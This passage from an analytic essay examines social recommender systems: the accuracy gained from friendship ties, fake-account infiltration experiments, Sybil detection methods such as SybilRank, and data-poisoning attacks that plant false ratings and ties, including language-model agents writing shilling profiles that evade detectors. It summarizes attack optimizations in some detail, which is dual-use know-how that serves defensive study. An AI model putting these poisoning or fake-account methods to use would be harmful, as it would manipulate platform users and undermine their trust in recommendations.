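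PULSE beats the best model without ties by 8 to 14 per cent, which is the strongest current evidence in favour of ties. But much of its accuracy comes from a training technique that hides some of a user's communities at random and rewards the model for producing a consistent embedding anyway. Without this technique, PULSE is less accurate than LightGCN on all three datasets. Removing the items that friends have used has a much smaller effect, lowering accuracy by 3 per cent on Yelp and 9 per cent on Epinions and raising it by 1 per cent on Douban-Book. PULSE still has its social communities in that test, so these figures understate the value of ties as a whole. All the scores come from a single run, so differences of 1 per cent may be noise.

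### The gain for new users

To imitate new users, Choi and colleagues deleted the histories of 500 randomly chosen people from the training data but kept their ties. On Yelp, LightGCN, which doesn't use ties, had an NDCG@20 of 0.0219. Using ties more than doubled that, to 0.0477 for GBSR, an earlier social model, and 0.0507 for PULSE. On Douban-Book, which has fewer ties per user, PULSE scored about twice as high as LightGCN, but GBSR scored slightly lower than LightGCN.

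On Yelp, PULSE's scores for these people were 72 per cent of its average for all users, and on Douban-Book they were 41 per cent. Friends can make up for a good part of a missing history, but how much depends on the service.

LightGCN is a weak baseline here because it has no data about the 500 people. A list of the most popular items would be a fairer one, since it needs no data about the user either. *Challenging the Myth of Graph Collaborative Filtering* (Anelli, Malitesta and colleagues, 2023) compared such a list with six graph models that did not use social ties. On data from the recipe site Allrecipes, where users had an average of only eight recipes in the training data, the list had higher recall than five of the six models.

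Social ties also improve accuracy only for users who have friends on the service. A new user may have neither ratings nor ties, and Meta's plans for friend bubbles include better recommendations for people with few friends.

PULSE also beat the strongest competing models among the most active quarter of users. Social ties may help people with long histories, or PULSE may simply be a better model. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a version without ties that is trained equally well.

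### Weak opponents and old data

The choice of baseline can matter more than the use of social ties. Anelli and colleagues closely reproduced the published results of the six graph models, but found that the original papers had left out several strong older methods. One of these methods recommends what people with similar records liked. Once tuned by Anelli and colleagues, it scored 48 per cent higher than LightGCN on NDCG@20 on a dataset of Amazon books. That gap is several times larger than most of the gains from ties.

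The datasets are a problem too. The LastFM data date from 2011 and cover 1,892 people. The Epinions data include 18,202 users in Choi and colleagues' tests but 1,497 in those of Tran and colleagues, who kept only users with at least ten records. That filter removes users with few records, whom social ties should help most.

Offline tests can also overstate how much accuracy social ties add. Suppose Ruth watches a thriller because the service shows her that Omar liked it. If researchers hide that viewing, a model with access to the tie will predict it more easily, even though Ruth had already found the film through Omar. Offline tests can understate the benefit too, because they don't count a good film that Ruth never came across as a correct recommendation. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) adds that the model that performs best on fixed data may not remain the best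 once its recommendations shape the data used to train its successor.

### Tests on live services

Platforms can avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning users to different recommenders. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report such a test at Meta in *ConnectionMind*. Their system uses a language model to follow paths from a user to a video through friends, groups, creators' pages and similar videos. It increased video watch time by 0.43 per cent.

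The 0.43 per cent gain in the Meta test is substantial for a mature service. According to *CREAD* (2024), new algorithms on the Chinese short-video app Kwai typically add only 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. But *CREAD* itself added 0.29 per cent by predicting watch time better. The Meta test also changed the whole method of recommendation at once, so we can't tell how much of its gain came from friends.

Meta also reports that friend bubbles increased watch time, but doesn't say by how much. It says that showing more videos with bubbles does not necessarily increase engagement, so it limits bubbles to close friends. Han and colleagues likewise found that the overlap between what a user views and what their connections view is concentrated in a few friends, pages and groups, and stays there over time.

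### When ties are worth using

Social ties are worth using for people with little history and several real friends, and on services such as Gowalla, where friends often do the same things. A service like LibraryThing, where friendship is a side feature, could probably drop them for established users and lose very little accuracy. Even where ties help, a recommender may not need many of them. In the 2013 study of ego networks, recommendations based only on a user's friends were no worse than those based on the whole network.

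Ruth's film service could measure how much accuracy social ties add by tuning its best model without ties as carefully as the social one, testing both on live users, and reporting results for new users separately. If ties don't improve accuracy for established users, the service could phase out friends' influence as each person rates more films. This would improve security most in models that don't already give friends less weight as a user rates more films. Dropping ties for new users such as Ruth would sacrifice accuracy for security, because they would lose the most accuracy without ties.

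## How fake accounts obtain real friends

Ruth must accept a false tie before it can change her list. An attacker needs an account, which is easy to get, and a real person's consent, which is harder. In the best field evidence, from around 2011, about a fifth of randomly chosen Facebook users accepted a friend request from a stranger's fake account, and more than half accepted when one of their friends had already done so.

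### One person, many identities

The term "Sybil" for a fake account comes from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, about networks of computers that share work without a central operator. Douceur distinguishes entities, such as people or machines, from the identities they present, which are all that other participants see. If no authority certifies these identities, a participant can check newcomers by testing them directly or by relying on identities it has already accepted.

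A direct test of whether two identities belong to different entities has to be something that one entity could not do for both at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a minute. But the puzzle must be easy enough for the honest participant with the least computing power, so an attacker with 50 times that power can pass as 50 participants. Unless everyone takes the test at the same moment, the attacker can also reuse the same computer to pass it under any number of identities. Online registration has the same weakness. Typing out distorted letters to prove that you are human takes only a few seconds, and an attacker can do it again for each new account.

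Relying on accepted identities to vouch for newcomers is no safer. If three are enough to vouch for a newcomer, an attacker who controls three can vouch for any number of further fakes. On a social network, having friends in common with someone works like being informally vouched for.

The company that runs a social network could verify identities itself by requiring a passport from every user, but *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) points out that asking for sensitive information or a payment may scare people away.

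### Friend requests from strangers

Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues, in *The Socialbot Network*, tested how Facebook users respond to fake accounts by running 102 of them for eight weeks. Software controlled the accounts, which had attractive profile photos and posted random quotations. The accounts first sent friend requests to random users, skipping anyone who had no friends or hid their friend list, and then to the friends of those who accepted. The researchers had their university's approval for the experiment and deleted the data after analysing it.

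| Who received the request | Requests | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Random users, from a male profile | 2,391 | 15.9% |
| Random users, from a female profile | 2,662 | 22.3% |
| Friends of people who had accepted | 3,517 | 54.6% |

The last figure may be slightly too low. Boshmaf and colleagues report 1,921 acceptances in that phase, but their overall total of 3,055 implies 2,079. The Register (2011) also gave 2,079, which makes the rate 59 per cent.

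The acceptance rate rose with the number of mutual friends, reaching 80 per cent. Boshmaf and colleagues attribute this to people's general tendency to connect when they have a friend in common. Some of the increase probably has another cause, because the two groups of users differed. People who accept strangers may have friends who are also unusually willing to accept them, as homophily would predict. Those friends also probably have more friends than average, since popular people appear on more friend lists, and users with more friends accepted strangers more often in the random sample. To isolate the effect of mutual friends, researchers would have to randomly vary how many each user saw.

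Ruth's exposure still depends partly on how careful her friends are. If each of her four friends has a 19.3 per cent chance of accepting the stranger, the average for random users, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one will. If Ruth's own chance of accepting is 54.6 per cent when at least one friend has accepted and 19.3 per cent otherwise, her overall chance is about 40 per cent, twice as high as if the stranger had approached only her. This calculation probably overstates the danger, because it treats her friends' decisions as independent and the whole increase as an effect of mutual friends. Ruth also has few friends, and users with few friends, whose recommendations a single tie can change most, were less likely to accept strangers.

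Facebook's defences blocked only 20 of the 102 accounts, all after users had flagged them as spam. Boshmaf and colleagues warned that such infiltration could undermine recommenders that use social ties to model trust.

*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, by Yang, Wilson and colleagues, examines fake accounts run by actual spammers on Renren, then China's largest social network. Renren gave the researchers access to its records, including friend requests that outsiders could not see. In a sample of 1,000 fake and 1,000 real accounts, users accepted an average of 26 per cent of the requests from fake accounts and 79 per cent of those from real ones, so most people could evidently tell the difference. The fakes improved their chances by approaching popular users and using photos of attractive young people. About 77 per cent of the fake profiles were female, compared with 47 per cent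 of Renren's users.

A fake account's friends were rarely friends with each other. Fifty friends form 1,225 possible pairs. At the average rates on Renren, about 47 of those pairs would be friends if the account were real, and fewer than one if it were fake. Renren used this signal, along with how many friend requests an account sent and how many were accepted, to ban about 100,000 fakes in roughly six months. The study does not report acceptance rates by number of mutual friends, so it cannot confirm the pattern on Facebook. In a longer version of the study, Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2014) caution that fake accounts on other networks may behave differently.

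*Friend or Faux* (2020), which uses Facebook's own data, found that users differ in how they react to fake accounts. Gizmodo reported that most tended to reject fakes, while a small group accepted fake and real accounts equally. If the same was true in 2011, the rate of 19.3 per cent came largely from a careless minority, and a cautious user's risk was much lower.

### How many fake accounts there are now

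Platforms currently report the number of fake accounts, but not how many friendships those accounts obtain. Meta (2026) reported taking action against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. It estimated that fake accounts made up about 4 per cent of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter and 5 per cent in the fourth.

In written evidence to the UK Parliament, Meta said the number of fake accounts it acted on had ranged from a recent high of 1.4 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to a low of 687 million in the second quarter of 2025. It said its automated systems found 99.9 per cent of the fakes in the latest quarter before any user reported them. In 2011, by contrast, Facebook blocked the researchers' accounts only after complaints. But the percentage covers only accounts that Meta eventually acted on, so it does not show how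 many fakes the company missed. The totals also do not show how many fakes lasted long enough to make friends.

Some fake accounts exist long before anyone uses them. In September 2026, Meta described about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, which it believes were a stockpile of "pre-aged" accounts. An account that has sent no requests gives a detector little behaviour to analyse. Facebook is also trying to help users decide whether to accept friend requests by adding alerts for suspicious ones, according to BroBible's *Meta Announces Removal Of 11M Facebook And Instagram Scam Accounts*.

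### Following trust through the network

The pattern of friendships can reveal fake accounts regardless of what they post. An attacker can create any number of accounts and connect them to each other, but each tie to a real user requires that user's consent. Yu and colleagues call these ties attack edges. A random walk moves repeatedly from one account to a randomly chosen friend. If there are only a few attack edges, a short walk that starts from a real user will seldom reach a fake account.

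Yu and colleagues designed SybilGuard for networks without a central operator. Each participant follows a path of fixed length through the friendships, and accepts a newcomer only if their two paths cross. At every account, the friend through whom a path arrives determines the friend through whom it leaves. Paths that cross the same attack edge, a friendship between a real user and a fake, therefore merge. This limits the number of fakes that can get in to $g \times w$, where $g$ is the number of attack edges and $w$ is the number of steps in each path. For a network of a million users, they used paths of about 2,000 steps, so one attack edge could let in up to about 2,000 fakes. They assumed that attack edges would be rare because ties would represent strong trust, such as between relatives or colleagues.

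A later system, SybilRank, suits a company that can see its whole network. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, start by giving trust to a few accounts that employees have checked. At each step, every account divides its trust equally among its friends:

$$T^{(i)}(v)=\sum_{u\in F_v}\frac{T^{(i-1)}(u)}{d_u}.$$

Here $T^{(i)}(v)$ is the trust of account $v$ after $i$ steps, $F_v$ is the set of its friends, and $d_u$ is the number of friends of account $u$. If the total trust is 1, $T^{(i)}(v)$ is the probability that a random walk from a checked account is at $v$ after $i$ steps. SybilRank stops after a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the number of users. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends, and employees inspect the accounts with the lowest scores.

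Suppose a network has four real users, Ana, Ben, Omar and Ruth, who are all friends with each other, and four fake accounts that are also all connected to each other. Ruth has befriended one of the fakes, the stranger. An employee has checked Ana, who starts with 100 points of trust. In the first step, Ben, Omar and Ruth receive 33.3 points each. In the second, Ruth passes a quarter of her points, 8.3, to the stranger. After the third, the fakes hold only 12 of the 100 points, although they make up half of the accounts. The table also gives the scores if each of the other three fakes befriends a different real user.

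| Account | Trust per friend, one attack edge | Trust per friend, four attack edges |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, whom the employee checked | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Ben and Omar | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Ruth | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| The stranger, Ruth's false friend | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Ana's false friend | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| Ben's and Omar's false friends | 0.7 | 2.3 |

With one attack edge, every real user scores at least four times as high as any fake. The method must stop early because after many steps every account would have the same score, about 3.8. With four attack edges, it fails even after three steps. Ana's false friend scores as high as Ruth, and Ana scores no higher than the other fakes.

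### When fakes have many real friends

Cao and colleagues found a similar decline in a simulation with 10,000 real Facebook users and 5,000 fakes. When the fakes had 1,500 attack edges, or an average of 0.3 real friends each, a random real user had only a 70 per cent chance of ranking above a random fake, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. The fake accounts in the 2011 Facebook experiment had 30 real friends each.

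Fake accounts on Renren were even harder to detect from their ties to one another, because about 80 per cent of the roughly 660,000 known fakes had no such ties. The largest connected group contained 63,541 fakes, with 134,941 ties among themselves and 9.8 million to real users. On average, each account in the group had about 155 real friends, and there were 73 ties to real users for every tie between fakes. Yang and colleagues concluded that looking for tight communities of fakes would not work on Renren.

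Yet SybilRank worked well on Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network. About 90 per cent of the 200,000 accounts it ranked as most suspicious were fake, compared with about 5 per cent of those that users reported. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because the Tuenti result shows that many fakes had few real friends but gives little information about fakes that had made enough friends to be ranked as less suspicious. Cao and colleagues designed the system for cheap, mass-produced accounts and acknowledge that fakes with many real ties can escape it. Those fakes are the most dangerous to a social recommender, because a fake account without real friends has no tie through which to influence anyone.

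Rejected requests provide evidence that attackers cannot easily remove. At Renren's average rates, about 15 of every 20 requests from a fake account would be refused or unanswered, compared with about 4 of every 20 from a real user. *SybilFence* (Cao and Yang, 2013) reduces the weight of an account's ties if many people have rejected its requests. Facebook (2020) describes an algorithm that also considers whom an account approaches and who accepts, and that can detect fakes after as few as 20 requests.

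*Integro* predicts which real users are likely to accept friend requests from fake accounts and gives less weight to their ties. Boshmaf (2016) reports that it was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank on Tuenti. Because precision cannot exceed 100 per cent, a tenfold gain means that SybilRank's precision was at most 10 per cent in that comparison, far below the 90 per cent in SybilRank's own test. Precision must therefore vary greatly with the accounts that employees inspect or with the time of the test.

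### Follows need no consent

The acceptance rates from Facebook and Renren apply only to mutual friendships. One-way follows need no consent, but a fake account usually gains little from one unless the target follows it back.

This difference also affects detection, because Cao and colleagues designed SybilRank for mutual ties. The method relies on attack edges being limited, but an attacker could create them at will if a service treated every follow as a mutual tie. It would be safer to pass trust only from a follower to the account that person follows. A fake account that followed Ruth would then gain trust from her only if she followed it back.

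### Profiles made by language-model agents

The fake accounts of 2011 posted random quotations, but a language model can now write posts in a consistent voice and reply to comments. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that these models make fluent text easier to produce and can simulate personas and social interactions.

Ratings are becoming easier to fake as well. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026), Nguyen, Pham and colleagues used language-model agents to generate fake rating histories in simulations on public datasets. The agents needed no training, whereas some earlier methods needed hours of it before they could produce a profile. Running the agents still costs money because each round requires calls to a language model.

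The agents' profiles were also harder for software to detect. Five published detectors caught between 26 and 35 per cent of them, compared with 57 to 92 per cent of the profiles from three earlier attacks. Only about a third of the accounts flagged in the agents' attack were fake, so banning every flagged account would have removed more real users than fake ones.

In Nguyen and colleagues' simulations, the fake accounts sent no friend requests, and the detectors examined ratings rather than the refusals that expose fakes on social networks. No real person had to decide whether to accept a fake account, so the results don't show whether a more convincing profile would persuade more people to accept a stranger. It might make little difference to people who accept only those they know.

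## Attacks that promote an item through false ties

A fake account with real friends can promote a product to them, but the attacker must choose what the account rates and whom it befriends. In 2019, Hu and colleagues showed how to calculate both for a seller who wants one item on particular users' recommendation lists. In their simulations, a single fake account got the item onto some of those lists, but most attempts failed even though the attacker knew the recommender's algorithm and every user's ratings and ties. Attacks that use only fake ratings can also promote items, without needing anyone to accept a friend request.

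*Hybrid attacks on model-based social recommender systems* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2017) combined false ratings with false relations, although Hu and colleagues later wrote that nobody had yet studied poisoning attacks on social recommenders. Wang and colleagues' survey of poisoning attacks groups an early attack on social ties with methods that follow a fixed strategy, which defenders can detect once they work out the pattern. The 2019 attack by Hu and colleagues instead calculates its ratings and ties from each dataset.

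### Choosing ratings and ties together

The recommender under attack is the matrix factorization model with a penalty on the distance between friends' embeddings. The attacker controls an account $s$ and chooses its ratings $r_s$ and its ties $e_s$ to solve

$$\min_{r_s,\,e_s}\;\sum_{k\in K}\;\sum_{j\in A_k}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r_{kj}-\hat r_{kt})}},$$

where the predictions $\hat r$ come from a model retrained on the genuine data plus $r_s$ and $e_s$. $K$ is the set of target users, $A_k$ is the list of items that the model recommends to user $k$, and $t$ is the promoted item. Each fraction is close to 1 if the promoted item is far behind item $j$ and close to 0 if it is far ahead. The sum is therefore a smoothed count of the items that the promoted one still has to beat. If the model predicts one more star for each of the ten films on Ruth's list than for the horror film, her count is 7.3.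 If the horror film draws level with all ten, it falls to 5.

The account can give at most $n_r$ ratings and form at most $n_e$ friendships. The cap on ratings helps it evade simple detectors, and the cap on friendships reflects how hard they are to get.

Testing each set of false data in this two-level problem requires retraining the model, so trying every combination of ratings and ties would take far too long. Hu and colleagues therefore let both vary continuously, so that a tie can have a value of 0.5, for example. They retrain the model, calculate which small change would reduce the count fastest, make that change and repeat, alternating between ratings and ties. At the end they keep the largest values that the budget allows and round them to whole numbers. This finds a good attack but not necessarily the best one, so a stronger attack may exist even when the success rate is low.

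### When a tie moves its target

To choose ties, the attacker needs to know how far each one would move a user's embedding. Write $e_{ks}$ for the strength of the tie between user $k$ and the fake account, and $g_{ks}$ for the similarity of their ratings. With the other embeddings fixed, the effect of strengthening the tie is

$$\frac{\partial u_k}{\partial e_{ks}}=\Big(\sum_j v_jv_j^{\top}+\big(2\beta\sum_f g_{kf}+\lambda\big)I\Big)^{-1}\,2\beta\,g_{ks}\,(u_s-u_k).$$

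The sum over $j$ covers the items the user has rated, and the sum over $f$ covers the user's friends, including the fake one. (Hu and colleagues print the formula without the factor $2\beta$ in front of $g_{ks}$, but it follows from their own equations. It scales all ties equally, so it doesn't affect which one looks best.)

The similarity sets the tie's weight, and the penalty pulls harder on embeddings that are further apart. The term in brackets measures how much the user's embedding resists this pull, and it grows with each rating and each friend. In the earlier single-number example, the stranger supplied 14 per cent of Ruth's embedding. That share would fall to 4 per cent if she had rated twenty films and 0.5 per cent if she had rated two hundred.

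An attacker cannot easily achieve both high similarity and a large distance between embeddings. If the stranger copies Ruth's four- and five-star ratings and then gives five stars to some horror films she has not rated, each horror film lowers the similarity but moves the stranger's embedding further from hers. In the table, the gap in taste is the share of horror films in the stranger's record, a crude stand-in for the distance that training would produce.

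| Horror films added | Similarity to Ruth | Gap in taste | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

An account that rates little except horror therefore has less pull on Ruth than a more balanced one.

### One target at a time

Hu and colleagues tested the attack on data from FilmTrust, a site for rating and sharing films. The data cover 1,642 users, 2,071 films, 35,494 ratings and 1,309 ties, so the average user had rated about 22 films and had fewer than two friends. The simulated recommender trained on 60 per cent of the ratings and listed ten films for each user. The attacker had one fake account in every test.

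For the tests on single users, the researchers picked three people at random and tried to promote 100 films to each, one film at a time, using a fake account limited to one tie. The films were those with the highest predicted ratings for that user. Ten of them were already on the user's recommendation list, so the success rate was 10 per cent even with no fake ratings. The rate rose as the fake account rated more films, then levelled off below 30 per cent.

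So 30 of the 300 attempts counted as successes before the attack began. If those films stayed on the lists, the attack added fewer than 60 of the other 270, or about 22 per cent at most. Every film was also already in the top 5 per cent of the catalogue for its target. An obscure film that starts near the bottom of Ruth's ranking would be much harder to promote.

Adding too many ratings could still weaken the attack, despite the levelling off. Hu and colleagues chose the number of ratings that worked best within the limit for each attempt, which would hide any such loss.

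They do not report what happens if the account gives the same ratings but has no tie, so the rise from 10 per cent to just under 30 is the combined effect of the ratings and the tie, in unknown proportions. The ratings alone might have quite a large effect, because the average FilmTrust film had about ten ratings in the training data, and one more could noticeably change its embedding, which the recommender uses for every user. An account with a tie but no ratings would have no effect, because it would have no similarity to anyone.

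### Two groups of friends

The researchers also attacked two groups of connected people, each made up of one of the two users with the most friends and that user's friends. The groups had 66 and 51 members. For each group, the researchers promoted one randomly chosen film that no member had rated. The fake account could rate only one film, and they varied its number of ties up to 14. Success rose with the number of ties and then levelled off, staying below about 14 per cent, or at most nine people in the larger group and seven in the smaller.

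These groups are far from typical of FilmTrust. The published densities imply that members averaged five to seven friends within the group, while the average user had fewer than two friends in total. Dense ties let influence spread by more routes, but they also give each person more real friends to outweigh the fake one.

The simulation also gives the account its friendships without modelling whether users would accept its requests. In 2011, random Facebook users accepted 19.3 per cent of friend requests from fake accounts. At that rate, the account would have to send about 52 requests to make ten friends, and the smaller group has fewer members than that. Later requests might be accepted more often, because people in such a group would soon see mutual friends, but the refusals would still give a detector evidence to use.

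### Whether the attack spread along ties

Hu and colleagues conclude that the attack reached people who had no tie to the fake account. In the group of 51, victims outnumbered false ties whenever there were fewer than ten ties. Each tie reaches only one person directly, so the attack must have reached the extra victims indirectly.

The logic is sound, but the stated range conflicts with the success rates. With nine ties, having more victims than ties would require at least ten victims, or 20 per cent of the group. There were at most seven, so the claim can hold only for six ties or fewer. Even then, at least one victim had no direct tie, which leaves open how the film got onto that person's list.

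The fake account moves a member's embedding, which in turn moves the embeddings of that member's friends. A false rating can also affect people's predictions without any ties, by changing the film's embedding. In Hu and colleagues' equations, a higher rating moves the film's embedding roughly towards that of the account that gave it, though it moves less if many other people have rated the film. The model then predicts a higher rating for anyone whose tastes resemble the account's.

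In the test, two people's similarity was zero unless they had rated at least one film in common. The account could rate only one film, and nobody in the group had rated the promoted one. Rating the promoted film would therefore have left the account with zero similarity to every member, and its ties would have had no weight. But success rose with the number of ties, so they apparently did have weight. If the code followed the published formula, the account must have rated a different film, which Hu and colleagues do not name, and the promoted film received no false rating.

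This makes it less likely that a false rating of the promoted film explains the extra victims. But it does not show that influence passed from friend to friend, because other films' embeddings changed too. When a befriended member's embedding changes, retraining adjusts the embeddings of the films that member has rated. If one of those films then drops off another member's recommendation list, the promoted film may take its place.

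There is also reason to expect a fake account to have little influence on its friends' friends. The average user had about 13 ratings in the training data. If a tie weighs as much as a rating and nobody has any other ties, the fake account supplies about 7 per cent of a friend's embedding but only about 0.5 per cent of that friend's friend's embedding. The share could be much larger for tastes about which people's ratings give no information.

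A cleaner test would keep the false rating fixed and count victims separately among direct friends, friends of friends and users with no path to the account. If the film reached unconnected users just as often, ties would not explain its spread. The published chart begins at zero ties, but Hu and colleagues do not discuss the result at zero or say whether the false rating was already in place. With only one random film per group, chance could also account for a victim or two.

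The attacker's formula for choosing ties counts only a tie's effect on the person at the other end. Any influence that spread further, to that person's friends, was therefore unplanned. An attack that also estimated this wider effect might do better.

### Several sellers at once

A seller who promotes a film this way may have rivals doing the same. *Planning Data Poisoning Attacks on Heterogeneous Recommender Systems in a Multiplayer Setting* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker should plan for them. The recommender uses ratings, a social network and a graph of related items, and an attacker can plant false data that takes all three into account.

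They treat the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and followers respond to what the leader has done. With one follower, the leader's false data $D_1$ and the follower's false data $D_2$ satisfy

$$D_1^*=\arg\max_{D_1} G_1\big(D_1,\,D_2^*(D_1)\big),\qquad D_2^*(D_1)=\arg\max_{D_2} G_2(D_1,D_2).$$

$G_1$ and $G_2$ measure how well each seller's item does after the recommender retrains on all the data. The follower looks for the best reply to the data already in place. The leader must predict the follower's reply to every plan it considers, then choose the plan that does best after that reply. Retraining is therefore the third level of the problem, after the leader's and follower's choices.

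Suppose the horror film's seller can create only one false tie. A tie to Ruth would raise the film's predicted rating for her by 0.5 stars, and a tie to Lena would raise Lena's by 0.4. But a rival is likely to befriend Ruth as well, which would cut the gain to 0.2. Lena has already watched the rival's film, so the rival would have no reason to befriend her. A seller who anticipates the competition therefore chooses Lena, even though Ruth would be the better choice without a rival.

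To calculate such plans, the researchers needed a substitute model that shows how each piece of false data changes the predictions. Yeh describes it as a graph neural network that takes in false links through the graph and false ratings through the training loss. In experiments on public datasets with one opponent, the method beat the earlier attacks the researchers tested by up to 10.6 per cent in the item's average predicted rating and by up to 11.4 per cent in the share of users who get the item in their top three (the hit rate).

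Both figures are the largest differences found, so the typical advantage was smaller. They show that anticipating a rival helps, but not how much the false ties contributed, because the method plans ties and ratings together. The leader also has to guess the rival's goals and resources, and a wrong guess could remove the advantage.

When rival sellers create false ties to the same people, they partly cancel out each other's promotion, so a simulation with a single seller may overstate the effect of one false tie. But the recommender then has to learn from several sellers' false data at once.

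### Promotion without ties

Many promotion attacks don't use ties. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) describes fake users who give a high rating to the promoted item and carefully chosen ratings to "filler" items. The attack could also be transferred to recommenders whose settings, or even algorithm, the attacker did not know. Hu and colleagues borrowed the 2018 paper's way of scoring an attack. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) describes a similar attack on matrix factorization, the basis of the model attacked in the FilmTrust simulation. It also tests the attack on recommenders that try to detect fake users.

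An attack may need only one fake account, even one with no social ties. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe SUI-Attack, a 2023 method that injects a single fake user and relies on a careful choice of items for it to interact with. They also describe two methods that target particular people without using ties. AutoAttack builds fake records that resemble those of the target group and tries not to change other users' recommendations. UBA allocates a limited number of fake users according to how hard each target is to influence.

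Real friendships can help such attackers too. ReverseAttack, also in the survey, uses social data to help infer records that the attacker cannot see.

Ratings-only attacks typically needed fake accounts equal to more than 1 per cent of all users, or over 10,000 accounts on a service with a million users. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduced that number by promoting two items together. The attacker first looks for a "trigger" item that the target users would readily accept. The fake accounts then promote the trigger and also interact with the target item, so that the recommender learns to associate the two. For example, to sell a horror film to fans of heist thrillers, an attacker might link it to a dark thriller that those fans would probably like anyway.

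Mao and colleagues assume an attacker who has part of the data but does not know the recommender's model. On Amazon book data, against one matrix factorization model, fake accounts equal to 0.1 per cent of users put the promoted item in the top 20 for 1.14 per cent of the real users tested. Half as many fake accounts put it there for 0.38 per cent. The nearest comparable attack did not put the item in any tested user's top 20 with either number of accounts.

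One fake account among FilmTrust's 1,642 users is 0.06 per cent, so the budgets are similar.

| | Hu and colleagues, group test | Mao and colleagues, Amazon books |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts, as a share of users | 0.06% | 0.05% to 0.1% |
| Attacker's knowledge | Algorithm, all ratings and all ties | Part of the data |
| False ties | Up to 14 | None |
| Length of list | 10 | 20 |
| Users who got the item | Under about 14% of 51 or 66 chosen people | 0.38% to 1.14% of those tested |

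If the Amazon rates held on a service with a million users, 500 accounts would reach about 3,800 people and 1,000 accounts would reach about 11,400, or roughly 8 to 11 people per account. The FilmTrust account reached at most nine people. The datasets and lists differ too much for an exact comparison, but these figures provide no evidence that an account with ties reaches many more people than one without.

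Ties may instead help an attacker concentrate the effect. On FilmTrust, up to one in seven members of a chosen group were recommended the promoted film, whereas the Amazon attack reached between one in 90 and one in 260 of the users tested. Some of that difference could come from the attacker's full knowledge of FilmTrust's data or from the dataset's small size. Running the same attack on the same recommender with the same ratings, and removing only the ties, would show how much the ties contribute. The group test comes close, since success rose with the number of ties, but the attacker's account could rate only one film. An account with a full set of filler ratings might have done as well without friends.

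A ratings-only attack must get past registration limits and bot-detection software, as Mao and colleagues acknowledge. An attack through ties must get past them too, and must also win over real people one by one. The extra effort is hard to justify for a seller who wants as many viewers as possible and does not care who they are. It makes more sense for someone who wants to reach Ruth and her friends in particular, or who wants to make a social recommender worse for everybody, as in *Multi-agent Attacks for Black-box Social Recommendations* (2023).

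## Attacks that spread damage through the network

A rival of Ruth's film service might gain more by making the service's recommendations worse for everyone than by promoting a single film. *Multi-agent Attacks for Black-box Social Recommendations*, by Shijie Wang, Wenqi Fan and colleagues (journal version January 2025), describes an attack of this kind called MultiAttack. They believe it was the first untargeted black-box attack on social recommenders. In simulations, MultiAttack lowered NDCG@10 by 14 to 24 per cent on a model that stayed fixed, but by only 3 to 9 per cent on models that retrained on the false data. In some newer recommenders, language models keep written notes about users and items, and a false claim can pass from one user's notes to another's even if the two users aren't friends.

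### What the attacker can see

The attacker in these simulations knows how popular each item is and who is friends with whom, because services such as Quora and Zhihu make friendships public. The attacker doesn't know how the recommender works or what real users have clicked on, but can read the recommendation lists of 50 "spy" accounts and checks them after adding every two fake users.

These lists don't reveal how accurate the recommender is, so the attacker needs a substitute measure. MultiAttack uses the share of rarely chosen items on the spies' lists:

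$$r=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{u\in S}\frac{|R_u\cap C|}{k}.$$

Here $S$ is the set of spy accounts, $R_u$ is the list of $k$ items that spy $u$ receives, and $C$ is the set of rarely chosen items. Wang, Fan and colleagues chose this measure because the share of such items fell as a model became more accurate in ordinary training. The attacker tries to raise that share again. The measure could mislead an attacker on a service that deliberately recommends unfamiliar items, but the published results don't depend on this measure because they use real accuracy scores.

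### Obscure items and distant communities

Before building the attack, the researchers ran pilot tests against GraphSAGE, a graph neural network that can compute embeddings for new users without retraining. They used ten fake users and data from LastFM and Ciao. Fake users who chose obscure items did the most damage, while those who chose very popular items could improve the recommendations.

A likely reason is that an obscure item has few genuine records to outweigh a false one. The LastFM data average about five listeners per musician. If a model averages the embeddings of a musician's listeners, one fake listener makes up a third of the average for a musician with two real listeners, but only 0.1 per cent for one with a thousand. Most people also prefer better-known items, so an obscure item that rises in a user's recommendations will often displace something the user would have liked.

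The pilot tests also compared three ways of choosing a fake user's friends: at random, from one community (a group of users with many ties to each other), or from different communities. Choosing friends from different communities did the most damage. On Ciao, choosing them from one community improved the recommendations.

Suppose Ruth belongs to a community of thriller fans, and a fake account has befriended equal numbers of thriller fans and horror fans. As in the earlier example of diffusion, each layer gives equal weight to a person's current embedding and the average of their friends' embeddings. After one layer, a quarter of the fake account's embedding comes from horror fans. If the account is one of Ruth's five friends, it supplies a tenth of her embedding in the next layer, so 2.5 per cent of her embedding comes from horror fans she has never met. If all the fake account's friends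 were thriller fans, it would pass Ruth the tastes of people like her, which might help a user who has rated only two items.

The most damaging ties would be among the hardest to get, because an account that spreads its friend requests across communities will have few mutual friends with anyone. Its friends would rarely know each other, which is one of the signs Renren used to detect fake accounts.

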